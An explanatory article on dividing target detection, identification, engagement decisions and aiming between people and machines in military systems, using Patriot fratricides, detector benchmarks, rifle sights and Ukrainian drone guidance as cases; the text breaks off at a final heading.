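# Dividing perception, decision and action between humans and AI in targeting systems

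## From sensor reading to shot: the jobs to be divided

A targeting system is the sensors, computers, weapons and people that an armed force uses to find an object, decide whether to attack it and carry out the attack. Machines have done part of this work for decades. Guided missiles steer themselves, and radar computers track many aircraft at once. The Patriot air and missile defence system, which the US Army fielded in January 1984, came with a mode in which it fires unless an operator stops it, according to *Patriot Wars* (2017) by the engineering psychologist John Hawley. Newer software combines reports from many sensors and picks out targets for people or weapons to act on.

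The division of labour matters because wrongly holding fire and wrongly firing can both kill people. A crew that holds its fire may lose the ship or city it is defending. An attack on something that was not a lawful or intended target, such as an airliner, is called a false engagement. If the victims belong to the crew's own or allied forces, it is also called fratricide or friendly fire.

Military engineers call the whole sequence a kill chain. *Mapping AI to The Naval Kill Chain* (2023), an article in the *Naval Engineers Journal*, explains that the metaphor fits because an attack needs a connected set of decisions and actions, and an interruption at any stage can break it. Each step uses the output of the one before, so a wrong identity assigned early will reach the person or program that fires unless somebody checks it against other evidence on the way. Air defence is the best-documented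 example and the source of most of the vocabulary, but a tank crew goes through much the same steps.

### Following one radar contact

When a missile battery's radar receives an echo, detection turns it into a contact, which is a report that something is at a certain range and bearing. The designers or operators have to choose how strong an echo must be to count as a contact. Lowering the threshold helps the radar detect small or distant objects, but it also fills the display with echoes from birds, waves and rain.

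Tracking joins a series of contacts into a track, the system's running record of one detected object's position, speed, course and assigned identity. The computer has to work out which new echo belongs to which existing track, and it can swap the records of two aircraft whose paths cross. It may also discard tracks. *AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024) describes a setting in Aegis, the US Navy's shipboard combat system, that removes tracks from the display if they meet preset criteria for false tracks, such as those caused by weather clutter. Operators cannot query a track once it has been removed from the display.

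Classification uses the track's speed, height and path to judge what kind of object it is. A steep and very fast descent suggests a ballistic missile, while a level path at airliner speed suggests an aircraft. Identification then labels the object friendly, hostile, neutral or unknown. Military writers sometimes call this label "classification" too, which blurs two questions that Hawley lists separately in his diagram of Patriot's decision cycle: "What is it?" and "Whose is it?" Answering one may not help answer the other. *Counter-Unmanned Aircraft System (CUAS) Capability for Battalion-and-Below Operations* (2018), a National Academies report on defence against small drones, notes that none of its levels of target acquisition confirms allegiance. The operator has to add intelligence and knowledge of where friendly drones are flying.

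The US joint manual on air and missile threats, *JP 3-01* (the edition before April 2023), describes two broad ways to identify an aircraft, positive and procedural. Positive identification rests on physical or authenticated evidence. Someone sees the aircraft, a sensor recognises its type from its radar return, or a controller matches the radar contact to a secure voice report of its position. In procedural identification, crews judge an aircraft by its behaviour. They assume it is friendly as long as it keeps to the prescribed route, height and timing, and may assume it is hostile if it breaks those rules and nothing else identifies it. They can also extend one aircraft's identity to others flying in formation with it, which the manual describes as "guilt by association".

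The best-known positive method is IFF, or identification friend or foe. The defender's equipment transmits a coded radio question, and a friendly aircraft's transponder should return the right answer. A correct reply is strong evidence that an aircraft is friendly, but a missing reply is much weaker evidence that it is an enemy. A friendly transponder may be broken, switched off or loaded with the wrong code, and a civilian aircraft has no military code to send. Many small military drones have no IFF at all, and some look identical to the enemy's. The ALSA Center's *MTTP for Combat Identification in a Joint Integrated Air Defense System (IFF)* (2002) sets out US service procedures specifically for conditions that hinder Mode 4, an encrypted form of IFF. Crews may still be tempted to treat a missing reply as hostile. Kahn and colleagues quote a 1991 Navy training manual that warned crews that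 their IFF equipment might well be malfunctioning, then told them to assume, if time was short, that a contact without the correct reply was an enemy.

Once a track has been identified, a person or a machine must judge how dangerous the object is before the decision to engage. A US Navy specification for technical manuals, *MIL-DTL-24784/3B (SH)*, lists the factors in this threat evaluation as the object's position relative to the defended zone, its identification, and its course, speed and altitude. An identification error can therefore raise or lower the threat ranking before anyone considers firing. The system or its crew also pairs the threat with a weapon that can reach it in time.

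The crew must then follow the rules of engagement, which are orders from a competent military authority on when, and within what limits, forces may start or continue to fight. They can forbid a pilot to fire across a border, for example, or at an aircraft beyond visual range. Air defenders also work under a weapons control status. Under "weapons free" they may fire at anything they have not identified as friendly; under "weapons tight", only at what they have identified as hostile; under "weapons hold", only in self-defence or on a direct order. A crew may therefore fire at an unidentified track under "weapons free" but not under "weapons tight", even if the sensor readings are the same.

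The doctrine also separates identification, commit and engagement authority. Identification authority allows a commander to assign the identity. Commit authority allows preparation, such as sending a fighter to intercept or directing a battery to track the object, but a unit still needs engagement authority before it can attack. Even when one unit holds both, *JP 3-01* treats the engagement decision as separate. Commanders also decide how certain the identity has to be. During a mass attack by aircraft and cruise missiles, a commander may accept weaker evidence of hostility, and a greater risk of friendly fire, so that no attacker gets through. In the manual, combat identification means reaching an identification good enough to support an engagement decision.

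Firing launches the missile, given an order and a computed aim. An engagement, the attack on one chosen target, lasts from the decision to fire until the weapon arrives. For most of that time, guidance corrects the missile's course using fresh measurements of the target's position from the battery's radar or a sensor in the missile. Better guidance makes a hit more likely whether or not the target was correctly identified. A Patriot operator can still abort the missile in flight, but only if someone notices the mistake in the seconds that remain.

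The last job is assessment. Sensors follow what is left of the target, and the crew or the computer judges whether the shot destroyed it, whether it missed, and whether another is needed. Radar can show that an aircraft has fallen, but the crew needs outside information to learn that it was the wrong aircraft, the same kind of information it lacked when it identified the track.

### Four stages, each with its own level of automation

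A single overall level of automation describes this sequence badly, because a battery may leave tracking entirely to a computer and firing entirely to a lieutenant. *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) offers a more useful description, dividing the work of any human-machine system into four stages: acquiring information, analysing it, selecting a decision and carrying it out. Designers can automate each stage to a different degree, so the model gives a system four levels of automation, where older accounts gave it one.

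The three researchers used a ten-step scale for the decision stage. At level 1 the computer offers no help. At level 4 it suggests one course of action, at level 5 it carries out its suggestion if the human approves, and at level 6 it gives the human a limited time to veto before it acts. At level 10 it decides everything and ignores the human. The difference between levels 5 and 6 matters when an operator fails to respond because they are distracted, confused or dead, since the system then holds fire at level 5 but shoots at level 6.

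The model fits an engagement fairly well. Perception covers the first two stages. Detection acquires information, while classification and identification analyse it. Tracking falls into both stages, because joining echoes into a record already involves some analysis. Threat evaluation is also analysis, and it feeds the choice of whether to engage, which is the decision stage. Firing and guidance make up the action stage. Assessment starts the cycle again with new information.

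Parasuraman and colleagues meant the model as a basis for deciding which functions to automate and how far, and they argued that automation "does not merely supplant but changes human activity". For example, when a computer takes over identification from an air defence operator, the operator has to supervise a display of the labels it assigns and judge when to doubt one, without having worked through the evidence behind it.

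### Three divisions of the work

Most targeting systems divide these stages in one of three ways. In aiming assistance, a person chooses the target and the machine helps the shot reach it. In engagement recommendation, the machine proposes targets or shots, and the weapon fires only after a person approves. In automatic engagement, the machine selects targets and fires within set limits, and a person may or may not be able to stop it. The table shows the typical arrangement in each.

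| Step | Stage in the four-stage model | Aiming assistance | Engagement recommendation | Automatic engagement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detection and tracking | Acquiring information | Person, often with a sensor's help | Machine | Machine |
| Classification | Analysing information | Person | Machine, sometimes with a person's check | Machine |
| Identification | Analysing information | Person | Machine, person or both | Usually machine |
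| Decision to engage | Selecting a decision | Person | Machine proposes, person approves | Machine, within limits that people set; a person may have a veto |
| Firing | Carrying it out | Person | Machine or person, after approval | Machine |
| Aim and guidance | Carrying it out | Machine | Machine | Machine |
| Assessment | Acquiring and analysing again | Person | Person and machine | Machine, sometimes with a person's check |

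People also make choices before the step in the table's first row. In every column, they have already positioned the weapon, written the rules of engagement and chosen the criteria the software uses to sort tracks. When engagement is automatic, these choices account for most of the human judgement in the attack. A weapon can also move between columns, since a crew may switch the same battery from recommending shots to firing them.

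### In, on and out of the loop

Public debate mostly uses just three terms. A human is "in the loop" if each engagement needs their approval, "on the loop" if they can only stop it, and "out of the loop" if they can do neither. Under engagement recommendation, a human is in the loop. Under automatic engagement, a human is on the loop during the veto window, when a supervisor can still stop the attack, and out of the loop otherwise.

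Official and expert definitions differ somewhat. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2023) matches the phrases to the categories of Directive 3000.09, the US Defense Department's policy on autonomy in weapons. It uses "out of the loop" for a weapon that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further human intervention, and "on the loop" for one whose operators can monitor and halt the engagement. Hawley uses "autonomy" only for systems that leave people no ability to intervene, and calls a loosely watched system with a working override "near-autonomous". He uses "in the loop" to mean that people keep selected key functions and make all or most of the decisions, which is looser than requiring them to approve every shot.

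The labels also depend on whether one counts decisions made before launch. A "fire and forget" missile homes on its target after launch without further help, and it may be impossible to recall. The directive still classes such missiles as semi-autonomous because a human operator selected the target, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2024). US policy also requires "human judgment over the use of force", but this does not mean that a person must approve each attack, as the Congressional Research Service (2026) explains. Someone has to judge the conditions in which the weapon will be used and choose to send it, but after that it may act on its own.

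These categories may soon change, because a presidential memorandum of June 5, 2026 ordered the secretary of defense to update the directive within 90 days. *Defining Autonomy*, an analysis from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, argues that the definition should cover the software that fuses sensor feeds and selects targets as well as the drone or missile. The perception stages would then count as part of the weapon.

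The loop labels currently cover only the decision to fire and omit who identified the target. Kahn and colleagues show that Aegis and Patriot automate identification and engagement through separate settings. A crew can therefore let the computer assign identities while keeping the decision to fire, and observers will still report a human in the loop. *JP 3-01*, however, uses the words "no man in the loop" to describe automatic identification, and warns that the function can lead to friendly fire, attacks on civilians and accidental protection for the enemy. Both descriptions can apply to the same shot if a person approved the attack but nobody checked the target's identity.

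The value of an operator's approval depends on what the operator knows apart from the computer's label. Suppose a computer marks 100 tracks as hostile and is wrong about two of them. An operator who sees only the word "hostile" cannot tell those two from the other 98. If the operator refuses one request in ten, correct and incorrect labels are equally likely to be refused, so on average false engagements drop from 2 to 1.8 and 9.8 real attackers go unengaged. An operator who approves everything leaves the error rate unchanged. This may happen because of automation bias, the tendency to rely on a machine's output more than its accuracy warrants. Real displays usually also show height, speed and course, and a crew may have a radio or a flight schedule to consult. With this information and enough time to use it, the operator can repeat part of the identification before approving the shot.

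## Machine perception: how targets are misidentified and why rare errors matter

Measurements of an object's speed, height and path, or the pixels of a video frame, rarely prove what the object is, because different objects can produce similar readings. For a few seconds, a diving jet can have much the same radar track as an incoming missile. Software therefore scores how well the evidence fits each type of object, and the operator's display shows a label when the score passes a threshold that someone has to choose. In older systems engineers wrote the criteria by hand, while in newer ones a neural network, a program that learns from labelled examples, produces the score.

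### The threshold and the base rate

A system with a low detection threshold flags nearly every attacker, but also many harmless objects. Raising the threshold avoids these false alarms, but the system then misses some attackers. Changing the threshold therefore reduces one kind of error only by increasing the other, while better sensors or software can reduce both.

The hit rate, H, is the share of hostile objects that the system flags as hostile. The false-alarm rate, F, is the share of all other objects that it wrongly flags. A crew facing an alarm needs to know how likely that alarm is to be true. That probability depends on H, F and the base rate, b, which is the share of all observed objects that are hostile.

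Among N objects, b × N are hostile, and the system flags H × b × N of them. It also flags F × (1 − b) × N of the others. Dividing the true alarms by all the alarms gives:

share of alarms that are true = (H × b) / (H × b + F × (1 − b))

The table applies the formula to an invented system watching 10,000 tracks.

| Threshold | Hit rate | False-alarm rate | Share of alarms that are true, 10 hostile tracks | Share of alarms that are true, 5,000 hostile tracks |
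|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 99% | 1% | 9% | 99% |
| High | 80% | 0.01% | 89% | 99.99% |

With the low threshold and ten hostile tracks, the system raises about 110 alarms, of which 100 are false. The same setting works well when half the tracks are hostile. A setting that suits a mass raid can therefore be dangerous when most aircraft are friendly. With the high threshold, most alarms are true in both situations, but the system misses on average two of ten attackers in the first case and 1,000 of 5,000 in the second.

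### Two errors in 41,000 sorties

The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the Pentagon, reviewed the performance of the Patriot air-defense system during the 2003 invasion of Iraq. It counted about 41,000 coalition sorties in 30 days, but only nine ballistic missiles that threatened areas under Patriot's protection. The batteries engaged all nine missiles, but they also fired on two coalition aircraft, killing three crew members.

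If each sortie counts as one harmless object and each engagement as an alarm, Patriot's false-alarm rate was 2 in 41,000, or about 0.005%. Its hit rate was 9 out of 9, and the base rate was 9 in 41,009, or about 0.02%. Putting these into the formula shows that 82% of the engagements were correct. The other 18%, 2 out of 11, were attacks on Patriot's own side, despite the low false-alarm rate.

The same false-alarm rate would have produced a much smaller share of false engagements in the war that Patriot's crews had prepared for. Against 900 ballistic missiles, two false engagements would have been about 0.2% of the total. The board judged that Patriot's largely automatic operation suited heavy missile attacks but was poorly suited to Iraq. To keep false engagements down to 1% with only nine real missiles, the system could have made only about one error in 450,000 sorties, 1/22 of its actual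 rate.

Testing could hardly have demonstrated a rate that low. As a rule of thumb, zero errors in n independent trials gives 95% confidence that the true error rate is below 3/n. Showing that Patriot would fire on fewer than one sortie in 450,000 would therefore take about 1.35 million sorties without an error. Tests can still reveal a problem. *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot* (Hawley, 2007), a study of the Army's efforts to fit the system to its operators, reports that a series of operational tests had already shown Patriot misclassifying tracks. Developers did not fully correct the fault in later software, and instructors did not cover it in operator training.

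The figure of 0.005% is less certain than the 18%, because sorties are only one possible denominator. Many aircraft never flew near a Patriot battery, while others passed several, each of which could have misidentified them. The board put the possible observations of friendly aircraft in the millions. If each of about 60 batteries had observed every sortie once, there would have been nearly 2.5 million observations and less than one false engagement per million. Two events are also too few to estimate the rate precisely. Even if the errors were independent, a standard 95% interval runs from about 0.0006% to 0.018% per sortie.

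A count of missiles fired at aircraft also leaves out some misidentifications. In a third incident, a US F-16 attacked a Patriot battery. Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* reported that the battery, left in automatic operation by its crew, had misidentified the jet as an enemy and targeted it. Other misidentifications may have occurred without anyone firing.

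### Why a friendly aircraft may not answer

IFF is supposed to catch such mistakes, but it can fail even when the transponder works and is coded correctly. The battery's interrogator may fail to send the query or receive the reply, or the software may attach the reply to the wrong track. In each case, the crew sees a track with no reply.

The Defense Science Board concluded that Mode 4, the encrypted IFF, "performed very poorly" in Iraq, as it had in many training exercises. An Army briefing obtained by Government Executive gives one reason: in earlier exercises and tests, aircraft received so many electronic requests that their transponders became overloaded. In Iraq, a Patriot battery shot down a British Tornado after receiving no IFF reply from it. Brookings' *Understanding the errors introduced by military AI applications* attributes the missing reply to a failure of either the aircraft's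 transponder or the battery's ability to receive the signal.

How strongly a missing reply suggests an enemy also depends on the base rate. Suppose that 2% of friendly aircraft fail to reply and that enemy objects never do. The board described a ratio of about 4,000 friendly sorties to each enemy missile in Iraq. At that ratio, there would be 80 silent friendly aircraft for every silent missile, so a crew that treated silence alone as proof of hostility would be wrong almost 99% of the time. If friendly and enemy objects were equally common, the same rule would be right about 98% of the time. The 1991 Navy manual's instruction to assume the worst when time was short did not adjust for this difference.

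Crews seldom rely on IFF alone, and a second check helps a great deal if it fails for different reasons. If one friendly aircraft in 1,000 briefly resembled a missile on radar and, independently, 2% did not answer IFF, only 0.002% would fail both checks. That is still about one aircraft in 41,000 sorties. Repeating the IFF query may not help, because a transponder with the wrong code will not answer any battery on its route.

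### How combined sensors produce false tracks

A battery could also learn an aircraft's identity from another battery, a ship or an airborne radar. To use that information, its software must match the track in the message to one of the battery's own. Two sensors measure the same aircraft at slightly different times and with different errors, so their reports rarely agree exactly. The designers must set how close two reports have to be for the software to treat them as the same aircraft.

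This threshold, too, can be set wrong in either direction. If it is too strict, one aircraft can appear as two tracks, perhaps with the friendly label on only one of them. If it is too loose, the software may merge two aircraft or give one of them the other's identity. Sensors that measure only direction can also produce tracks where nothing is flying, which engineers call ghosts. When two such sensors each detect the same two aircraft, their lines of sight can cross at four points, only two of which are real aircraft positions.

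Matching tracks is harder when the equipment belongs to different military services. In 1995 Philip Coyle, then the Pentagon's director of operational testing, attributed problems in recent tests partly to systems that used different message formats, terminology and algorithms for correlating tracks, according to Government Executive. Ten years later, the Defense Science Board found that the communication links and the ability to correlate tracks from different sensors were "simply not there". A Patriot battery's closest connection was to its battalion headquarters, and in some cases even that link was weak.

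The Army tried to fix many of these faults with new Patriot software. When it tested the upgrade with a retrained unit, dropped and wrongly correlated tracks were still "all-too-frequent", Hawley reports, and simulated fratricides occurred again.

### How well AI recognises military vehicles

Neural networks have extended automatic recognition from radar tracks to photographs and video. A detector draws a box around each object it finds, labels it and gives a confidence score. Researchers usually measure its performance by average precision. They lower the confidence threshold step by step, record the share of detections that are correct at each hit rate, and average those shares. A detection normally counts as correct only if the overlap between its box and the true box is at least half of the total area the two cover. An average precision of 30% therefore does not mean that a detector is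 right 30% of the time.

The most demanding recent test is *Comparative Study of Out-of-the-Box Technology for Automatic Target Detection and Recognition* (Liezenga, Nijskens and colleagues, 2026), which ran eight families of publicly available detectors on 3,316 frames of military field footage from France and Norway. The footage had never been public, so the models could not have been trained on it. The best detector reached an average precision of 29.3%. On a stricter measure that also rewards drawing a tight box around each object, no model exceeded 10% for objects smaller than about 32 by 32 pixels seen from the air, while several exceeded 50% for large objects.

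These low scores partly reflect the test's design. None of the models had trained on military images, and some lost marks because the box they drew around a tank left out its gun barrel. The task was easy in another respect, because the researchers merged tanks, trucks and cars into a single class, "vehicle", so a detector could earn full marks without distinguishing a tank from a car.

Extra training on civilian drone footage raised one model's score on aerial images from 17.5% to 27.1% but cut its score on images taken from the ground from 26.9% to 18.9%. Liezenga and colleagues concluded that capable systems still need training on military images.

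With such training, scores can be much higher. In *Domain shift-robust object detection with GenAI image editing*, Stein, Eker and colleagues (2026) trained a detector on 360 pictures of 15 types of military vehicle. It scored 86.6% on new pictures of uncamouflaged vehicles, even though it had to name the type. Another 2026 study, summarised by the research aggregator ScienceToStartup, further trained a model that handles both pictures and text, and reached 98% accuracy on radar images. General-purpose models are also improving. The best object detection score on *Vision Evals*, a benchmark of everyday images from the software vendor Roboflow, is about 85%, but the European field test did not include models of that kind.

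High scores on selected pictures do not carry over directly to a search of a battlefield. The pictures in Stein and colleagues' test were mostly close-ups of vehicles, so vehicles were far more common in them than in footage of mostly empty countryside. Suppose a detector searches a million patches of ground, 100 of which contain a missile launcher. If it detects 90% of the launchers and raises a false alarm on 0.1% of the other patches, it will find 90 launchers and raise about 1,000 false alarms, so only about 8% of its alarms will be true.

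Targeting also requires finer distinctions than many other uses of imagery. In *Sensing the Threat* (Pierson, 2026), a former director of analysis at the US National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency calls computer vision mature and blames institutions for adopting it slowly. The paper acknowledges that an intelligence analyst often needs to know only that something is a tank, whereas targeting may require telling a T-72 from a T-90, another Russian-designed tank. Even the exact model does not show which side a tank belongs to if both armies use it, as Russia and Ukraine do with the T-72.

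### Camouflage, weather and decoys

A detector learns from a sample of conditions, and an enemy has a strong incentive to create conditions outside that sample. When Stein and colleagues tested their detector on camouflaged vehicles, its score fell by about 30 points. They then used an image generator to add artificial camouflage to some of the training pictures and retested the detector on real photographs. The table shows average precision, in per cent, on a scale that gives higher scores when the detector's boxes fit the vehicles tightly.

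| Test pictures | Trained on uncamouflaged vehicles only | With artificial camouflage added to training |
|---|---|---|
| No camouflage | 86.6 | 87.7 |
| All camouflage types | 56.8 | 69.9 |
| Foliage | 54.1 | 74.2 |
| Netting | 60.4 | 74.8 |
| Multi-spectral covers | 75.4 | 70.9 |

Foliage and netting reduced the detector's performance most because they break up a vehicle's outline. Multi-spectral covers, which also hide a vehicle from infrared and other sensors, change its surface more than its shape. The image generator produced poor pictures of these covers, and training on them gave no benefit until the researchers adjusted the generator with 14 real examples. The best version then scored 79.8% on these covers but did somewhat worse on the other types. The vehicles were generally easy to see in the pictures, so the detector's main difficulty was telling similar types apart. Detecting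 a hidden vehicle at long range would be harder.

Researchers design some paint patterns by calculating which colours and shapes will most reduce a detector's confidence. *Physical Adversarial Camouflage through Gradient Calibration and Regularization* (2025) tested such patterns against YOLOv3, an older detector, on a vehicle in five simulated conditions, including night, fog and rain. The score for a normal vehicle averaged 89.6% and ranged from 79% to 94% across these conditions. One earlier pattern lowered the average to 63.5%, a bigger drop than any of the conditions caused, while another lowered it only to 86.5%.

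The effects of real weather are harder to isolate. The European field footage included Nordic snow and French rain, but all the Norwegian video was shot from the ground and all the French video from the air, so it's unclear how much of the difference in results was due to snow. Thermal cameras help at night, but *YOLOatr* (2025) notes that leading detectors underperform on infrared images in tactical settings. It cites a 2020 study that reached 68% accuracy for one vehicle type at 1,000 metres, though that figure is now mainly of historical interest.

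Camouflage lowers the hit rate, whereas decoys raise the false-alarm rate and also lower the base rate by adding objects that look like targets but are not. Trevithick's *Drones Are Creating New Opportunities For The U.S. Army* (2026) reports that deception is becoming a primary task for the Army's uncrewed vehicles. There are far fewer public measurements of how often decoys fool military recognition software than of how often camouflage does. In simulations described in Anthropic's *Measuring tactical intelligence targeting and conventional weapons capabilities of AI models* (2026), tracking software written by current AI models did not consistently handle camouflage, evasion or decoys.

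### Machines and human analysts

The best-known comparison between AI and human analysts concerns Project Maven, the Pentagon programme that began applying AI to drone video in 2017. Bloomberg reported in 2024 that Maven had correctly identified objects in tests about 60% of the time, compared with 84% for human analysts working with the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps. Those figures predate current models. They also omit false-alarm rates, so they don't show whether an alarm from Maven was more or less likely to be true than one from an analyst.

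Earlier figures for Maven seem to conflict. Trajectory's *Operationalizing Project Maven* repeats a report that the software was about 80% accurate in identifying people, vehicles and buildings a week into its first combat trials. But according to the journalist Katrina Manson's history of the programme, which Lawfare reviewed, more than half of Maven's early detections were wrong. Both could be true if the 80% was the share of objects present that Maven detected, because false alarms can still outnumber correct detections when those objects are rare. During one US raid, the software also detected someone hiding in bushes whom none of the human screeners had seen.

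Even accurate analysts cannot examine everything that machines scan. One analyst would need 85 years to review a day's images from the satellite company Maxar, according to a 2022 estimate in CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*. Software can search all the images, but a larger search produces more false alarms even if the error rate stays the same. How many of those false alarms human reviewers catch depends on how much time and what other evidence they have.

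Little public information exists on how accurate the latest systems are in combat. Shoker and Dorsey (2026) write in *Testing the Limits* that the United States struck more than 13,000 targets in the first 38 days of its war with Iran, with AI helping to generate and prioritise them. An error rate of 1% would mean more than 130 misidentified targets. Nobody outside the military can calculate the real number, and Shoker and Dorsey argue that claims of AI-enabled precision cannot be verified without independent testing and open reporting.

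Casualty records offer only an indirect check on misidentification. Shabibi (2026), in *Maven's dawn*, examined the military's early use of AI in Somalia and found that civilian harm rose, with no evidence that the software had reduced it. The increase alone does not show how often the software misidentified people or vehicles, because civilian deaths also depend on the number of strikes, and a strike on a correctly identified target can kill people nearby.

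## Aiming assistance: a person picks the target and the machine helps hit it

Aiming assistance leaves recognition mostly to people, while the machine corrects for distance, movement or a lost radio link. This avoids many of the recognition errors software makes but keeps those people make. Current examples include rifle sights and small attack drones, which differ in how much time passes between the person's choice and the hit, and in whether the person can still call off the attack during that time.

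### A sight that computes where to aim

A bullet drops as it flies, so a soldier firing at a distant target has to estimate the range and aim high by the right amount. The XM157, a rifle sight that the US Army now calls the M157, does this calculation. It contains a laser range finder, environmental sensors and a ballistic computer, according to *Next Generation Squad Weapons*, a report by the Pentagon's Director of Operational Test and Evaluation (DOT&E), which assesses new weapons independently of the services that buy them. The sight shifts the aiming mark to allow for the bullet's path, as the trade publication Soldier Systems Daily explains.

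The soldier still spots the figure, judges whether it is an enemy, puts the mark on it and pulls the trigger. The soldier can lower the rifle at any time before pulling the trigger, but nobody can stop the bullet once it is fired.

*Soldiers Give the Army's New Rifle Optic Low Ratings* (2025) reported that the Army wanted the sight to make hits more likely and shorten the time to engage. DOT&E's public reports do not give hit rates with and without it. Soldiers rated the sight's usability "below average/failing" in an October 2023 demonstration. The rifle and sight together also had a low probability of completing a 72-hour mission without a critical failure, but DOT&E did not say publicly how low, or which of the two usually failed.

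After some technical changes, the Army tested the weapons again at Fort Campbell, Kentucky, in October 2024. The U.S. Army's *Revolutionizing operational testing* says the assessment combined mock battles with live firing on ranges. The next annual edition of DOT&E's *Next Generation Squad Weapons* reports that soldiers consistently passed their shooting qualification and showed they could engage targets at extended distances. But most of the M250 automatic rifles fitted with the sight did not keep their zero, the alignment between sight and barrel. Without that alignment, a shot can miss even if the sight calculates the bullet's drop correctly. Complaints about the sight's ergonomics also persisted.

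The Army changed the rifle, the ammunition and the sight together, so even a published improvement over the old rifle would not show what the sight contributed. A fair comparison would have the same soldiers fire the same rifle with the computed mark switched on and off. DOT&E may not run one, since it ended its oversight of the programme's operational testing in July 2025, saying that the testing was complete. *Pentagon Cuts to DOT&E Could Endanger Troops*, from the watchdog group Project On Government Oversight (POGO), notes that the defense secretary had cut the office's staff by more than half that May. Results from the current M7 may also soon be out of date, because the Army planned to begin fielding a lighter rifle, the M8, in December 2026 (Seck, 2026, *It's official*).

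Soldiers' opinions are a poor substitute for hit rates, because soldiers can like a device that has no measurable effect in combat missions. Levesque, Banko and Binsch (2015), in *Professional Soldier Assessment of a Rifle-mounted Target Hand-off System*, tested a related idea in a computer simulation, using a sight that showed soldiers the targets their comrades had marked. The eight Canadian infantrymen who used it liked it, but they suffered 17 casualties in eight attack missions with the system and 15 in eight missions without it, a difference well within chance. They also did not stop enemy shooters significantly faster. With so few participants, the experiment could have missed a moderate benefit.

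### A sight that holds the shot

The SMASH sight, made by the Israeli company Smart Shooter, also times the shot. Wasserbly (2023) explains in the defence publication Janes that its software finds objects in the sight's view and draws boxes around them. The shooter selects one and locks on to it, and the weapon fires only when the sight is aligned to hit, allowing for the target's movement. Defense Mirror's *Never Miss a Target* (2020) describes a version in which the shooter holds down the trigger until the system fires.

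The shooter consents to a shot for the short time they hold the trigger, and the machine fires when the sight lines up with the target. Letting go before then should cancel the shot. If a comrade steps into the line of fire, the shooter may have less time to stop than with an ordinary rifle, where the shooter decides both whether and when to fire.

SMASH also helps the shooter spot possible targets. According to Forces News, the X4 version, which British forces use against drones, draws a box around an object after detecting movement such as spinning rotors, and blocks the trigger until it has calculated a firing solution. Spinning rotors suggest the object is a drone, but the shooter still has to find out whose it is.

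The public hit rates for SMASH come from its maker and its users, and no test office has published a report verifying them. A British squadron leader told Forces News that a trained user could hit with the first round up to 80% of the time. A Smart Shooter executive claimed a 95% probability of hitting small drones at 170 metres, according to Potomac Officers Club's *Smart Shooter to Provide US Army With Rifle-Mounted Counter-Drone Fire Control System*. The Dutch army tried the sight for two days in harsh weather at ranges of up to 200 metres. Shephard Media's *Dutch troops conduct more SMASH C-UAS trials* reported Smart Shooter's claim that the soldiers hit all 67 target drones with up to three locked shots each.

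Soldiers can get a perfect score even if a fair number of their shots miss. If each shot has an 80% chance of hitting and the shots are independent, three shots at each drone will hit 99.2% of drones, and the chance of hitting all 67 is about 58%. Even with a 65% chance per shot, soldiers would get a perfect score about one time in 20. The Dutch result is compatible with the British officer's estimate and with a somewhat lower one. None of these accounts gives the same soldiers' hit rate with an ordinary sight, so the size of the improvement is unknown.

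The British firm SEA studied a similar technique, which it calls "coincident firing", and judged it promising. But its parent company, Cohort plc, said in *Assisted engagement for soldiers could be a game changer* that the open questions needed trials in more representative conditions. The US Army is already expanding its use of SMASH against drones, according to Army Recognition's *U.S. Army Expands SMASH 2000LE Fire Control Systems*.

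### Drones that finish the approach

Pilots in Ukraine steer small explosive drones by watching video from an onboard camera. They often lose the link just before impact, because a hill blocks the signal or a portable jammer disrupts it within 200 to 300 metres of a valuable target. Many drones can now fly this last stretch on their own. CSIS's *Ukraine's Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*, based on dozens of interviews with officials, soldiers and manufacturers, describes how the pilot flies to the area, finds and confirms a target on the screen, and locks on. The onboard software then flies the drone into the target. Russian developers say operators of their Tyuvik drone also choose the target before the drone strikes on its own, according to the Institute for the Study of War's *The Battlefield AI Revolution Is Not Here Yet*.

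In one widely used Ukrainian system, the pilot can make small corrections after locking on, as long as the link holds. Once the link fails, the pilot can do nothing more. The choice of target therefore becomes final at a moment that depends on terrain and enemy jamming, and that the pilot may not be able to predict.

The pilot also has to lock on before the drone reaches the jammer, so must often identify the target from farther away than when flying by hand all the way in. A truck looks only a third as tall from 300 metres as from 100, and many of these drones carry cheap analogue cameras with poor resolution. The aid can therefore leave the pilot less certain of what the target is, even though it makes a hit more likely.

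The published success rates are high but rest on weak evidence. CSIS took its figures from interviews. The last row of the table is a claim by the founder of The Fourth Law, a company that makes guidance modules, in the Kyiv Independent's *AI drones in Ukraine*.

| Who or what flies the final approach | Attacks that succeed | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Pilot, most missions | 10–15% | Interviews with operators |
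| Highly skilled pilot | 30–50% | Interviews with operators |
| Onboard guidance | 70–80%, up from 10–20% | Interviews |
| Onboard guidance, one brigade | 80%, up from 20% | Maker's claim, preliminary |

CSIS describes the improvement as three- to fourfold, but a rise in the success rate from 10–20% to 70–80% could be anywhere from 3.5-fold to eightfold. For a highly skilled pilot, the gain may be only about twofold. CSIS also reports that units now need one or two drones per target instead of eight or nine. This largely restates the change in success rate, since a unit needs about eight drones on average for each success at a 12% rate and 1.3 at 75%.

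None of these figures comes from a controlled trial. Units that receive the guidance modules may also have better drones or easier targets. "Success" may mean different things, since operators told CSIS that a drone using the guidance will probably hit a tank but not necessarily its weakest point. Kate Bondar, a senior fellow at CSIS, told the Kyiv Independent that she suspected marketing was behind much of the talk about AI in Ukrainian drones.

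Still, onboard guidance almost certainly helps against jamming. RSIS (2026), a school of international studies in Singapore, judged that by mid-2026 Russian jamming had failed to keep pace with Ukrainian drones, partly because onboard guidance no longer needs a link to the operator. Onboard guidance also makes the drones easier to use. CSIS found that soldiers could learn the automated functions in 30 minutes to a day.

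Ukrainian units also counter jamming with fibre-optic drones, which leave the pilot in control. Each drone trails a thin cable that carries the video and commands, so there is no radio signal to jam. Vivdych (2026) reports in *20% to 70%: Ukraine's National Guard rewired its drone war around cables* that these drones now make up 70% of those the National Guard uses, up from about a fifth. As long as the cable holds, the pilot can watch the target and turn away until the last moment. Jamming alone therefore does not force an army to give the machine control of the final approach, although a cable limits where a drone can fly.

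### How better aim affects a mistaken attack

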